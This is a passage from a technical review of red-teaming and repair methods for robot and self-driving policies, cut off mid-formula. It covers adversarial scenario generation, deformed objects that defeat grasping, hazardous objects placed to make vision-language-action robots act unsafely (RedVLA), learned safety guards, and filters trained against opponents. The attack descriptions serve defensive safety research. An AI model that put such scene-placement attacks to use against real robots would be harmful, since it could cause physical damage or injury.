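Much recent work on driving builds on closed-loop adversarial training (CAT; Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2023) or uses it as a baseline. CAT starts from recordings of ordinary traffic and turns each one into a dangerous scenario designed to make the current policy fail. The policy trains on these scenarios, and CAT then generates new ones against the improved policy. If the car learns to give way to vehicles that turn across its path, that attack stops working and CAT has to generate a different one.

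CAT chooses an attack by splitting the probability of a dangerous encounter into factors that ordinary motion-prediction models can estimate, then multiplying them. If another driver turns across the road with probability 0.05, and the tested car would then be in the way with probability 0.6, the product is 0.03. A driver who mounts the pavement might be almost certain to hit the car, but if only one driver in 10,000 does that, the product is at most 0.0001. The turn is the better attack because it is both dangerous and fairly ordinary.

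Zhang and colleagues tested CAT on hundreds of recorded scenes in the simulator MetaDrive. In scenes left out of training, the policy trained with CAT drove more safely both in the original traffic and in the dangerous versions, which used the same style of attack as in training. Nie and colleagues later tested policies against attacks from several generators and found that each policy tended to do best against the generator it had trained with. The CAT-trained policy had the lowest collision rate in CAT's scenes, but in other generators' scenes its performance dropped more than that of a policy trained with SAGE, Nie and colleagues' own system.

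*Lamarck's Driving School* (2026) warns that such training may also bias a policy towards worst cases, and that it does not show which sequence of training scenarios produces improvements that carry over to other driving. Mei and colleagues addressed part of the problem by requiring scenarios in the loop to be solvable, but rare events can still take up too much of the training even if they are all solvable.

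### Geometric Red-Teaming

Work on robot arms provides the clearest example of a single revision, from the search for failures to a repaired policy on a real machine. In *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation*, Goel, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for small changes in an object's shape that make a robot fail to grasp it, plug it in or pull it open. They call the resulting objects *CrashShapes*.

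The search starts with a *mesh*, a model of the object's surface made of small triangles. Some points on the mesh, the *handles*, can move, while others, the *anchors*, stay fixed. When a handle moves, the surface around it stretches smoothly. With M for the original mesh, θ for the list of handle movements and D(M, θ) for the deformed object, the red team looks for the θ that minimises

S(π, D(M, θ)), subject to D(M, θ) ∈ G(M)

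S is the policy's success rate with that object, and G(M) is the set of plausible deformations. In practice, the method relies on the anchors, the smooth stretching and, optionally, a limit on the handles' average movement to keep deformations plausible, with no separate test of plausibility. If the limit is 2 mm and a candidate's handles move 3 mm on average, the method shrinks every movement by a third.

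GPT-4o chooses the handles from about 25 numbered points shown in four views of the object. It proposes groups of points, such as the rim of a bowl, and then ranks them. It gives priority first to deformations that resemble real objects and then to those likely to cause problems for the robot. It chose poorly on parts such as USB connectors, so a person can choose the handles instead.

The red team then tries ten deformed shapes at a time for ten iterations. In each iteration, it randomly adjusts half of the handles on each shape, runs the policy in the simulator and copies the shapes with the lowest success rates into the next batch. It tests each plug shape with 128 simulated insertions from different starting positions. The search takes between half an hour and four hours per object on one graphics processor.

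Across 22 household objects, the worst shape cut grasping success by an average of 76% relative to the original. With the limit on handle movement, the reduction was 58%. Random deformations of the same handles still produced a 65% reduction, so the policy's general weakness with unfamiliar shapes caused much of the drop. All these figures are probably a little too high, because the lowest of many noisy success rates is partly due to bad luck.

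Goel and colleagues then fine-tuned two policies that insert a plug into a socket. One received only measurements of the arm's position and the target, and the other also received a cloud of 3D points from depth cameras. For the first policy, they made two separate copies and trained each on one CrashShape together with the original plug. They trained the second policy on five CrashShapes and the original plug. The training algorithm was *proximal policy optimisation*, a common form of reinforcement learning that limits how much the policy changes in each update, and the researchers stopped it early. The table gives success rates in simulation:

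| Policy and training shapes | CrashShapes, before | CrashShapes, after | Original plug, before | Original plug, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurements only, first CrashShape | 25.0% | 87.8% | 96% | 87.5% |
| Measurements only, second CrashShape | 45.0% | 93.8% | 96% | 96.0% |
| With depth cameras, five CrashShapes | 31.3% | 81.3% | 86% | 87.3% |

The paper rounds the improvement to a rise from 20–45% to 80–95%. Performance on the original plug held up in two rows but fell by 8.5 percentage points in the first, a drop that would be unusual by chance with 128 trials, although the paper describes performance as preserved. The policy in the first row had no direct information about the plug's shape, so it may have learned a way of inserting that worked better for the CrashShape than for the original.

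Whether fine-tuning is worthwhile depends on how common the first CrashShape is in deployment. If a share q of the plugs have that shape and the rest are normal, fine-tuning gains 62.8q points and loses 8.5(1 − q). The gain exceeds the loss only when q is above about 12%. In a factory where one plug in a hundred has this shape, the fine-tuned policy would fail more often overall than the original.

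The researchers also 3D-printed both CrashShapes and tried each 40 times on a real arm, without any further training:

| Policy | Original plug | First CrashShape | Second CrashShape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 90% | 22.5% | 55% |
| Fine-tuned on the first CrashShape | 85% | 90% | not reported |
| Fine-tuned on the second CrashShape | 95% | not reported | 82.5% |

On the first shape, the arm's successful insertions rose from 9 to 36 out of 40, far too large a change to be luck. The changes on the original plug amount to two insertions in 40 and could easily be luck. In a separate grasping test, with 20 attempts each, deforming a mustard bottle cut the real-world success rate from 80% to 30%, and deforming a screwdriver cut it from 90% to 35%. The researchers did not retrain the grasping policy in this study.

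The two cells marked "not reported" would show whether the repair generalises. Each fine-tuned policy was tested only on the original plug and on CrashShapes from its own training. These results show that fine-tuning can teach a policy to handle the CrashShapes it trains on, but the policy may still fail with a different bent plug. The method also does not identify the cause of a failure, so an engineer who wants to predict which other plugs will cause trouble has to work out the cause by hand.

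### Gains on new objects

Training for new objects requires many CrashShapes from many objects, but the search is too slow to produce them. At two hours per object, a thousand objects would take one graphics processor almost three months. *Red and Blue Teaming for Robust Manipulation Under Geometric Robustness* (Goel, 2026) replaces the search with CrashGen, a diffusion model trained on handle movements found by earlier searches. Given a cloud of points from an object's surface, CrashGen proposes damaging handle movements in seconds, and the same stretching method turns them into a new mesh. In simulation, CrashGen produced shapes that made the policy fail for more than 80% of objects it had not trained on.

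Goel then fine-tuned the grasping policy Contact-GraspNet on both the original objects and CrashGen's variants. On objects left out of training, its grasping success was up to 21% higher in simulation and up to 30% higher on a real robot than that of a policy fine-tuned on the original objects alone.

These gains are smaller than the rise of more than 60 points on a single CrashShape, but they are better evidence that the policy has become more robust. The objects were new, and the comparison policy had also been fine-tuned, so extra training alone does not explain the difference. Both figures are maxima, so typical gains may be smaller. The comparison also doesn't show how much of the benefit came from using damaging shapes and how much from using varied ones. Testing that would require a third policy, fine-tuned on the same number of random deformations. That policy might perform about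 as well, since random deformations had a strong effect in the earlier study.

### How much adversarial data to use

The plug and grasping policies both trained on a mixture of difficult and ordinary objects, but neither study tested different proportions. *RiskStage* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested different proportions for driving. It rebuilds a recorded street in 3D and inserts a car that would hit the tested car if the tested car kept to its recorded path. It keeps the scene only if it finds a way for the tested car to avoid the collision. A planner then supplies a safe path for the policy to imitate.

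The researchers fine-tuned three driving models, UniAD, VAD and DiffusionDrive, and drew each training example from the distribution

P_ρ = (1 − ρ) · P_original + ρ · P_adversarial

where ρ is the proportion drawn from the adversarial dataset. Every model saw the same total number of examples. At ρ = 0, it trained only on computer-rendered versions of the original scenes, so any effect of the rendering itself was present in the baseline too.

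Xie and colleagues used two kinds of test. In an *open-loop* test, the model plans the next three seconds from a recorded position, and the researchers check whether following the plan would cause a collision. The model never drives, so one bad plan cannot affect the next situation. In a *closed-loop* test, the simulator carries out each plan, and the model has to plan again from the resulting situation. The closed-loop score multiplies the share of the route completed by a measure of safety and comfort, so higher is better.

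| Proportion ρ | Open-loop collisions in adversarial scenes: UniAD / VAD / DiffusionDrive | Closed-loop score: UniAD / VAD / DiffusionDrive |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 19.3% / 21.4% / 19.1% | 0.331 / 0.185 / 0.297 |
| 25% | 17.6% / 20.0% / 17.9% | 0.413 / 0.221 / 0.306 |
| 50% | 18.1% / 20.0% / 17.8% | 0.377 / 0.245 / 0.348 |
| 75% | 17.0% / 19.8% / 17.2% | 0.238 / 0.220 / 0.295 |
| 100% | 16.9% / 19.5% / 16.7% | 0.304 / 0.214 / 0.295 |

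In the open-loop test, all three models did best at 100%. In the closed-loop test, where the models had to drive, UniAD did best at 25% and the other two at 50%. This difference seems to have more to do with letting the models drive than with the closed-loop scenes being reconstructions of ordinary recordings, because collisions in open-loop tests on ordinary scenes were also lowest at 75% or 100%. Rougher driving may be one reason. At 75%, UniAD stayed within the comfort limits on acceleration and sudden changes of motion only 40% of the time, down from 81% at 0%.

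The exact percentages deserve little weight. The closed-loop test had only ten scenes, the researchers trained each model once per proportion, and UniAD's score falls sharply at 75% before rising again at 100%. The proportions also overstate how much of the training data was adversarial. RiskStage found usable attacks for 549 of the 700 training scenes and filled the remaining places with ordinary ones, so "100%" means about 78% and "25%" means about 20%. A blue team could reasonably start with a minority of adversarial data, try several proportions and choose between them with a closed-loop test. Choosing by the open-loop results here would have led it to a version of UniAD that drove worse than the one with no adversarial training.

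### Staying close to the old policy

Another way to limit side effects is to penalise large changes to the policy itself. Dawson, Parashar and Fan (2024), in *RADIUM*, do this by treating repair as a matter of probability. Let θ₀ be the parameters of the old policy and φ₁ to φₙ the failures found so far. C(θ, φ) is the cost of policy θ in scenario φ, so higher is worse, and a run counts as a failure when the cost exceeds a threshold C*. RADIUM draws repaired policies with probability

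p(θ) ∝ p₀(θ; θ₀) · exp( −(1/n) Σᵢ [C(θ, φᵢ) − C*]₊ )

The first factor is a bell curve centred on the old parameters, so it favours small changes. The second factor favours policies that bring the cost of the failures below the threshold. The bracket [ ]₊ leaves positive values unchanged and flattens negative ones, so passing a scenario by a wide margin is favoured only slightly more than passing it narrowly.

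Suppose that the old policy exceeds the threshold by 3 in one scenario and by 2 in another. Candidate A makes a small change that fixes the second failure and reduces the first to 2. Candidate B makes a large change that fixes both. With invented penalties for distance, and negative brackets treated as zero, the logarithms of the probabilities are:

| Policy | Average excess cost | Penalty for distance | Log-probability |
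|---|---|---|---|
| Old policy | 2.5 | 0 | −2.5 |
| Candidate A | 1.0 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| Candidate B | 0 | 3.0 | −3.0 |

Candidate A is about 4.5 times as probable as B, even though it leaves one failure unrepaired. If the blue team doubles the width of the bell curve, the penalties shrink to a quarter, and B becomes more probable than A. The width therefore sets how much change the blue team will accept to get a complete repair.

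RADIUM keeps a population of candidate policies and a population of failures. Searching for only the single most probable policy would be ordinary retraining with a penalty on the squared distance from the old parameters. RADIUM moves each candidate slightly in the direction that raises its probability, adds random noise, and sometimes rejects the step. The noise helps it escape repairs that are only locally good. The weight on failures starts near zero, so early scenarios resemble ordinary ones, and increases during training. RADIUM draws new failures after each revision because the old ones may no longer make the new policy fail.

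Dawson and colleagues tested the repaired policies on 1,000 scenarios per task, drawn from an assumed deployment distribution instead of from the red team's search. On tasks without cameras, such as keeping a group of drones in radio contact, the policies failed less often than those from comparable methods that looked for a single worst case. They also tested a repaired policy on a one-tenth-scale car that steered with the help of a depth camera. In 20 randomly drawn scenarios, it failed a fifth as often as the original policy, though that ratio is rough because there were so few runs. In the simulated version of this task, part of the added safety came from avoiding a risky overtaking manoeuvre.

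This approach is weak because it uses closeness in parameters as a proxy for closeness in behaviour. A tiny change to a network's parameters can alter its decision in a borderline case, and a large change may sometimes have no important effect. RADIUM's formula accounts for scenarios that the old policy passed only if they happen to be among the sampled φᵢ.

Experiments with an earlier version of the method show why the list of failures is a poor test of the repair. *A Bayesian approach to breaking things* (Dawson and Fan, 2023) tested each repaired system on its own list and on 100,000 random scenarios. It compared the method with two rivals, one that trained on random scenarios and one that trained on attacks found by following the slope of the cost function. On two tasks, a drone formation and a power grid, both rivals appeared to have repaired every failure on their lists, but many high-cost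 failures remained in the random scenarios. Training on random scenarios sometimes gave a lower average cost than Dawson and Fan's own method, so they suggest combining random scenarios with predicted failures during repair, much as RiskStage later did for driving.

### Protecting cases that already work

A blue team can also explicitly require that a repair preserve the cases that already work. Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues (2023) developed Incremental Simulated Annealing Repair (ISAR) for this purpose in *Repairing Learning-Enabled Controllers While Preserving What Works*. One of their test systems was a simulated underwater vehicle that had to stay between 10 and 50 metres from a pipe for 30 seconds. They divided its possible starting conditions into 2,000 regions, each covering 10 centimetres of distance and one degree of heading.

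The researchers then used a verification program called Verisig to try to prove that the vehicle would succeed from every point in each region. Verisig can fail to find a proof even when a region is safe. The researchers also simulated 100 starting points per region. Verisig proved 141 regions safe, the simulations produced at least one failure in 896, and the other 963 had neither a proof nor an observed failure.

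ISAR protects the proven regions and repairs the failing ones one at a time, starting with those closest to success. At each step it makes a small random change to the parameters and calculates

E = (average of r over failing starts) + λ · (average of log r over protected starts)

where r is the robustness score from signal temporal logic, positive for success and negative for failure. The logarithm makes near-failures in the protected regions expensive. A protected start contributes 0 when r is 1, but −4.6 when r is 0.01. The constant λ sets the balance between repair and protection. ISAR usually keeps changes that raise E and occasionally keeps one that lowers it, which stops the search from getting stuck. But it rejects any change that makes even one protected start fail. After a region is repaired, its starts join the protected ones, and at the end Verisig checks every region again.

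The second test system was Mountain Car, a standard problem in which a car has to drive out of a valley. Lu and colleagues compared ISAR with the same random search without protection and with a method that followed the slope of E:

| Method | Underwater vehicle: failing regions repaired | Underwater vehicle: proofs lost | Mountain Car: failing regions repaired | Mountain Car: proofs lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
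| Following the slope | 0 of 896 | 0 of 141 | 0 of 523 | 0 of 366 |
| Random search, no protection | 730 of 896 | 9 of 141 | 189 of 523 | 29 of 366 |
| ISAR | 730 of 896 | 0 of 141 | 123 of 523 | 0 of 366 |

Following the slope repaired nothing, because every step it tried made some protected start fail. This casts doubt on RADIUM's assumption that small parameter changes are safe. Protecting those starts did not reduce the number of repairs for the underwater vehicle, but it reduced them by about a third in Mountain Car.

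The totals behind this table qualify both results. For the underwater vehicle, the unprotected search left 166 failing regions, the same number it had not repaired, so the nine regions that lost their proofs showed no actual failures in simulation. In Mountain Car, ISAR repaired 123 of 523 failing regions, which should have left 400, but the final count was 410. Ten regions that had shown no failures before the repair must therefore have started to fail. ISAR preserved the proofs for all 366 proven regions, so these must have been ten of the 11 regions with neither a proof nor an observed failure, which ISAR does not protect.

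Proofs like these are practical only for small systems. The underwater vehicle's controller had two hidden layers of 32 neurons, and only two numbers in its starting state varied, yet checking a region took almost four minutes on average, or about 130 processor-hours for all 2,000 regions. For a policy that works from camera images, a blue team could keep ISAR's acceptance rule but replace the proofs with a library of scenarios that the old policy passed, rejecting any revision that fails one of them. The Mountain Car result suggests that this library should include every scenario the old policy appears to handle, even if nobody has proved it. A strict rule may reject every revision, in which case the blue team can leave the policy unchanged and put a guard around it.

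## Adding a rule, guard or safety filter

A guard doesn't change the policy's parameters, so the robot behaves as before in scenarios where the guard never acts. This avoids the side effects of retraining, but the blue team has to decide when the guard should act. It must act often enough to prevent the failure, but not so often that the robot can't do its job.

| Kind of guard | What it takes to build | How people can check it | Usual cause of a needless stop |
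|---|---|---|---|
| Written rule | Somebody who has thought of the hazard, and sensors that measure whatever the rule mentions | Read it, and sometimes prove what it prevents | The rule is broader than the hazard |
| Learned detector | Many labelled examples of safe and unsafe behaviour | Test it on more examples | A harmless scene resembles the unsafe examples |
| Filter trained against an opponent | A simulator, a definition of failure and a limit on disturbances | Replay the simulated recovery behind each decision, and for some versions prove a guarantee | The filter prepares for a disturbance that rarely comes |

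### Written rules

In the home-robot game, the blue team writes rules such as a ban on approaching the vase from above. To enforce a rule while the arm is moving, engineers can turn it into a *control barrier function* h(x), which is zero or more whenever state x is allowed. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, describes a system called AEGIS that uses such a function. AEGIS takes the movement the policy has chosen and finds the closest one that keeps h from falling below zero.

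For a gripper that must stay at least 10 cm from a vase, h is the distance between them minus 10 cm. A common version of the method lets h shrink no faster than a constant times h. If the constant is 1 per second and the gripper is 15 cm from the vase, h is 5 cm, so the gripper may approach at no more than 5 cm per second. If the policy outputs a velocity of 20 cm per second towards the vase and 10 cm per second sideways, the filter reduces the speed towards the vase to 5 cm per second and leaves the sideways speed unchanged.

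RoboGuard, another system in the survey, uses a language model to translate plain-language rules into temporal logic. This kind of reasoning runs about once a second, which is too slow to correct each movement, so the survey pairs it with a faster geometric check.

People can read a rule and argue about it, which they can't do with a network's weights. But a correct rule still fails if the vase's position is estimated wrongly from the camera image, and it covers only the hazards that somebody thought to write down. The 10 cm rule would also block useful work, such as dusting the vase.

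### A knife in the arm's path

A learned detector needs many examples of a robot misbehaving, but a competent robot seldom misbehaves. *RedVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) produced such examples by adding one object, such as a knife or a wine bottle, to an ordinary scene without changing the policy or the instruction. Every scenario had to be solvable.

Each scenario started from a recording of the arm doing the task without the extra object. Simple rules picked out the places where the gripper closed, travelled more than 5 cm in a second, or moved repeatedly up and down. A person then put the object in one of these places, ran a test policy and adjusted the object until the policy did something unsafe. This took three to five minutes per scenario.

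An object placed for one policy may be slightly out of the way for another, so the second stage refines its position automatically:

pₖ₊₁ = pₖ + α · (x* − pₖ) / ‖x* − pₖ‖

Here pₖ is the object's position after k adjustments. For a collision, x* is the point where the gripper came closest to the object, and for an unwanted grasp, x* is the nearest point where the gripper closed. Each adjustment moves the object a distance α, normally 1 cm, towards x*, and α halves if the object would overlap something else. If the arm misses a bottle by 3 cm and then repeats the same movement, at most three adjustments will put the bottle in its way. The search stops at the first violation or after ten adjustments.

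Zhang and colleagues define violations with a function φ(s, a), which is 1 when a particular event happens and 0 otherwise:

- An *immediate* violation occurs as soon as φ = 1, for example when the gripper picks up the knife.
- A *cumulative* violation occurs when Σφ over the whole run exceeds a limit, for example when the arm keeps knocking a bowl.
- A *conditional* violation needs one event followed by another, such as turning on the stove and then putting a book on it.

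They tested six vision-language-action models on 135 scenarios in ten hazard categories. The table shows the models with the lowest and highest attack success rates, averaged over the categories of each kind:

| Kind of violation | Scenarios | OpenVLA | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 99 | 94.9% | 96.6% |
| Cumulative | 22 | 86.5% | 96.7% |
| Conditional | 14 | 26.2% | 93.7% |
| Average of all ten categories | 135 | 64.9% | 95.5% |

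OpenVLA's average is lower due more to limited ability than to caution. It completed only about 54% of long tasks in ordinary scenes, and a robot that can't operate a stove can't use it to burn a book. The average also gives a category with three scenarios the same weight as one with 35. If every scenario counted equally, OpenVLA's average would be about 87%.

The red team could make up to ten adjustments per trial to reach these rates. When Zhang and colleagues reran the refined scenes on the same models, a single run produced the violation between 46% and 71% of the time. That is still very high, and it is a better guide to what would happen if somebody left a knife in that spot. With no added object, violations occurred in only 0.5% of runs with π0, one of the models.

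In 36% to 64% of all runs, depending on the model, the robot finished its task but also committed the violation. A test that recorded only task success would have counted those runs as successes. The problem also appeared on real arms running π0 and π0.5. The attack success rate was above 80% in ten trials per task when a knife rested on the target object or cups stood along the arm's path.

Some of RedVLA's scenes are less fair to the robot than others. In one example, the annotator replaced a moka pot with a black book, and the robot, told to put the pot on the stove, put the book there instead. A better robot could have left the book alone, but it might not have been able to do the task. RedVLA also needs a list of hazards and violations in advance, so it shows how easily a known kind of accident can happen but won't discover a new kind.

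### A detector trained on the failures

Zhang and colleagues used the unsafe runs to train SimpleVLA-Guard, a small network that reads 1,024 numbers from inside π0 at every step and outputs a risk score between 0 and 1. Its dataset had 400 unsafe runs and 400 safe ones. Half the safe runs included a hazardous object that the robot had avoided. Otherwise, the guard could have learned to raise the alarm whenever a knife was present. In unsafe runs, the early steps counted for less in training, since the robot had not yet done anything unsafe.

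The guard halts the robot when the score exceeds a threshold that changes during the run. The researchers set a threshold for each of 100 stages so that about 5% of safe runs would exceed it at that stage. A safe run therefore has many chances to trigger a false alarm, although these chances are not independent, because a run with a high score at one stage is likely to have a high score at the next.

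| | Tasks used in training | Two tasks left out |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success without the guard | 90.9% | 98.3% |
| Attack success with the guard | 31.4% | 46.7% |
| Reduction in percentage points | 59.5 | 51.6 |
| Relative reduction | 65% | 52% |
| Loss of success on ordinary tasks | 4.08 points | 10.00 points |

The paper's headline reduction of "up to 59.5%" is thus in percentage points. On unfamiliar tasks, the guard prevented fewer violations than on familiar ones and reduced ordinary work by more than twice as much, and almost half of the attacks still succeeded. Those attacks were also the kind the guard had trained on. The paper reports no new search against π0 and the guard together. Such a search might find hazards that the guard misses.

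The guard works only with π0, and it would probably need retraining whenever π0 is retrained, because it reads π0's internal numbers. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) argues for keeping the guard separate from the model, with one layer that monitors the robot and another that can block its plans or movements. *EMBGuard* (2026) is closer to that design. Its detector takes a camera image and a proposed action, classifies the action as risky or not, and describes the hazard in words, so a person can check whether the reason makes sense. Its training data contains about 15,100 pairs of images and actions covering seven kinds of risk.

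SimpleVLA-Guard can only halt the robot, which is reasonable for an arm at a table. A walking robot that freezes in mid-stride falls over, and a car that stops abruptly on a motorway may cause a crash, so these machines need a guard that can carry out a recovery manoeuvre.

### Training a filter against an opponent

Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac (2022), in *ISAACS*, trained such a recovery controller by making it play against a disturbance. The robot's next state is f(x, u, d), where x is its present state, u is the controller's action and d is the disturbance. The disturbance stands for wind, shoves and errors in the simulator, and has to stay within a set D that the designers choose. A margin g(x) is negative when the robot has failed, for example by hitting an obstacle. The value of the game is

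V(x) = max over u of [ min over d of min{ g(x), V(f(x, u, d)) } ]

V(x) is the smallest margin the system will ever have, starting from state x, if the best controller faces the worst disturbance. As in FREA, the sign of V shows whether an escape still exists, but here V(x) ≥ 0 means that one exists, and it has to work against every disturbance in D. A perfect filter would override the policy only when the policy's next action could make V negative. Computers can calculate V exactly for systems with up to about six state variables, but a four-legged robot may have 36.

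ISAACS therefore approximates the solution with three neural networks. One estimates V, one is the safety controller, and one chooses the disturbance. The disturbance network is updated more often, so it can adapt to each version of the controller. Training draws opponents from a leaderboard of the strongest past ones, because a controller that faces only the latest opponent may lose the ability to beat earlier ones.

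Hsu and colleagues tried three ways of turning these networks into a filter for a small simulated car. The car had only five state variables, so they could also calculate the true worst disturbance and use it to attack each filter:

| How the filter decides | Runs without a failure |
|---|---|
| It takes over when the estimated V falls below zero | 94% |
| It simulates the safety controller against the learned disturbance, and takes over if the car fails | 99% |
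| It checks the safety controller against every disturbance in D | 100% |

The choice of starting points helped all three. The test used 395 points from which the learned safety controller could survive the worst disturbance but the ordinary driving policy could not. In a wider test, the safety controller failed when started from 10.4% of the states where a perfect controller would have stayed safe.

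Only the last filter in the table comes with a proof of safety. It simulates the policy's next action followed by H steps of the safety controller. For each step, it calculates a region that contains every state the disturbances could produce, and it allows the action only if none of these regions includes a failure. Hsu and colleagues prove that once a check succeeds, the car stays safe for at least H + 1 steps, or about five seconds in their longest test. Each later successful check renews the guarantee for H + 1 steps from that point. The guarantee becomes permanent if the safety controller always brings the car to a state where it can remain safe indefinitely, such as stopped off the road.

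The proof assumes that the disturbance stays within D, that f is otherwise correct and that the car knows its own state. It doesn't cover a gust stronger than the designers allowed for or an obstacle the sensors missed. The regions also have to include all the error from a simplified calculation of the car's motion. In the experiment, the researchers allowed for that error by enlarging the disturbance limits by 5%, which is sensible but doesn't prove that the regions include all of it.

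The proof's main advantage is that it does not require either learned player to be good. A poor safety controller makes the filter too cautious, because the simulation shows failures that a better controller would have avoided. A poor opponent is more dangerous, because a recovery that succeeds against it in simulation may fail against a real disturbance. The filter with the proof avoids this problem by not using the learned opponent at run time. The other filter does use it, and its simulated match wrongly predicted safety in 12% of the states where the safety controller would lose to the worst disturbance.

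### Four-legged robots

Checking every disturbance has a price. According to Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Gameplay Filters*, the filter with the proof overrode the policy about five times as often as an ideal filter would. For four-legged robots they went back to simulating a single match against the learned opponent, with this switching rule:

- If Δ = 1, the robot follows the policy.
- If Δ = 0, the safety controller takes over.

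The filter computes Δ by simulating one step of the policy and then the safety controller, with the learned opponent pushing the robot throughout. Δ is 1 if the simulated robot reaches a stable stance within H steps without falling, and 0 otherwise.

Requiring a stable stance matters because a robot can be toppling but not yet have hit the ground when the simulation ends. With a lookahead of ten steps, the robot never fell in simulation when the filter required a stable stance. At short lookaheads, a filter that required only that the robot not fall did worse than the walking policy with no filter.

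Nguyen and colleagues trained the filter with simulated forces of up to 50 newtons on the robot's body, roughly the weight of 5 kg. They then pulled a real robot, the Ghost Robotics Spirit S40, while it walked, and separately sent it over uneven ground that it had not met in training:

| Controller | Runs without a fall, pulled | Pulls withstood | Runs without a fall, uneven ground | Average time on uneven ground |
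|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking policy alone | 0 of 10 | 6 of 16 | 5 of 10 | 16.4 s |
| With a filter based on estimated V | 4 of 10 | 22 of 28 | 5 of 10 | 33.5 s |
| With the gameplay filter | 7 of 10 | 53 of 56 | 10 of 10 | 41.2 s |

In all three runs where the robot fell with the gameplay filter, the strongest pull exceeded the 50-newton limit. The researchers could not reproduce each pull exactly, so small differences mean little, but the improvement over the unfiltered policy is too large to be due to chance. The result on a second robot, the Unitree Go2, is less impressive, because the gameplay filter kept it upright in 8 of 10 runs and the manufacturer's own walking policy did so in 7 of 10 without any filter. The filter can clearly prevent falls when the policy is weak, but the only evidence that it improves a good policy is that difference of one run.

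The researchers also trained new opponents in simulation, each to defeat one finished controller. The gameplay filter kept the robot safe in 84% to 89% of 1,000 games against random forces, but in only 3% against the opponent trained to beat it. Some of those games may have been unwinnable, since no other controller in the test survived that opponent in more than 17% of games. Even so, the filter's built-in opponent had clearly not prepared it for the worst forces within the limit. Nguyen and colleagues say the method should not have sole charge of a system where a failure would be catastrophic.

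### Later filters

*MAGICS* (2024) partly fills the gap in the theory by proving that, under its assumptions, training settles at a local equilibrium, where neither player can gain from a small change to its strategy. That makes training more dependable, but the opponent may still have missed a very different and more damaging attack.

*Winning a Won Game* (2026) uses a filter that has to help the robot complete a task and keep it safe afterward. In one test, a Go2 robot had to jump a 25 cm gap and stay upright after landing. A filter designed only to avoid falls rarely let the robot complete the jump, and one designed only to get it across left it liable to fall on landing. The filter designed to do both succeeded significantly more often over 1,000 simulated attempts per filter, under forces of up to 30 newtons. It also worked on the real robot.

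The opponent's behaviour in training also matters. *LEAP-CBF* (2026) trained filters to keep a Go2 robot away from a drone that flew in a straight line at constant speed, then tested them on real machines against a drone that kept turning towards the robot. The LEAP-CBF filter was best at avoiding collisions and at getting the robot closer to its destination. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses a filter earlier, while robots are still learning to compete against each other. It first trains each robot's filter against a worst-case rival, then trains the robot to play the game with the filter running.

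All of these methods need a simulator or a formula for the robot's motion. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) plays the game inside a *world model*, a neural network that learns from data to predict what happens next. The opponent alters the predictions, and training stops a simulated run once it strays too far from the data. This could extend the method to tasks that are hard to simulate, such as handling soft objects, but any guarantee would also depend on the world model's accuracy.

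### How often to step in

Each of these guards has a setting that trades missed failures against needless stops. In the ISAACS experiment, the filter based on estimated V went from 94% to 100% safe when it took over at 0.05 instead of zero, but it also intervened more, about as often as the filter with the proof. Finding the right setting takes trial and error, which is hard to do before the robot is in use.

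*Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) found that two learned guards had false-alarm rates from about 3% to 27% on harmless household tasks. On the same tasks, the completion rate was as low as 45% with a guard, compared with 62% without one, and one guard made the agent about 20 times slower.

When hazards are rare, even a low rate of needless stops can mean many lost jobs for each violation prevented. Suppose one job in 1,000 contains a hazard like those in RedVLA, and a robot with SimpleVLA-Guard does 100,000 familiar jobs. The guard would prevent about 60 violations in the 100 hazardous jobs and lose about 4,100 of the ordinary ones, or nearly 70 lost jobs for each violation prevented. That isn't worthwhile if the violation is a spilled cup of water, but it probably is if the robot is swinging a knife near a child. A blue team could reasonably set a low threshold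 for stopping a robot that is handling a knife and a high one for a robot that is handling a cup, but SimpleVLA-Guard's single risk score doesn't distinguish between the two.

Making each intervention smaller also helps. When the gameplay filter intervenes, the safety controller takes over the whole robot, which is one reason the S40 took two and a half times as long to cross uneven ground. *Shield-Loco* (2026), another filter for legged robots, instead searches for a safe movement as close as possible to the intended one, much as AEGIS does for arms. After a false alarm, the robot then takes a slightly altered step and can keep walking.

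## Running repeated rounds and deciding when to stop

Every revision changes which scenarios are dangerous, so the red team has to search again and the blue team may have to revise again. Progress over repeated rounds depends largely on what each team keeps from earlier ones.

### Taking turns

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) set the pattern for robots. One network controls a simulated robot, such as a one-legged hopper, while a second network pushes on parts of its body. The game is zero-sum, and the two networks take turns training, each for a fixed number of iterations while the other stays frozen.

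On five simulated tasks, policies trained this way scored higher than policies trained without an adversary, even when nothing pushed the robot during the test. They also performed better when the researchers changed the robot's mass or the friction of the ground.

Later researchers found the procedure less dependable. In *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020) studied systems with linear dynamics and a quadratic cost, which are simple enough to analyze exactly. Alternating updates could produce a controller that made the system unstable, unless the starting controller could already withstand the adversary. With such a starting controller, training provably converges on a slower schedule, in which one side finishes optimizing its response before the other takes a step. The hopping robot in Dennis and colleagues' experiment,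 whose score collapsed to zero, had a similar problem.

### Braking early and braking late

Even when training doesn't collapse, it can go round in circles. Suppose a car can brake early or late when something happens ahead. Early braking works well when another car cuts in but is dangerous with a tailgater close behind, and late braking has the opposite strengths. The numbers are invented:

| Controller | Crash rate, cut-in | Crash rate, tailgater |
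|---|---|---|
| Brakes early | 5% | 30% |
| Brakes late | 30% | 5% |

The car starts out braking early. The red team finds that it crashes when another car is tailgating it, so the blue team trains only on tailgaters, and the car learns to brake late. In the next round, the red team finds that it crashes when another car cuts in front of it, and the blue team trains it back to braking early. Each revision cuts the crash rate in the scenario under repair from 30% to 5%, but the rate in the other scenario rises to 30%, so the worst-case crash rate stays at 30%. A chart of only the scenarios under repair would show an improvement every round.

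Smaller training steps don't cure this. Let q be the probability that the car brakes early, and p the share of the red team's scenarios that have a tailgater. The crash rate is then

17.5% + 50% × (p − ½)(q − ½)

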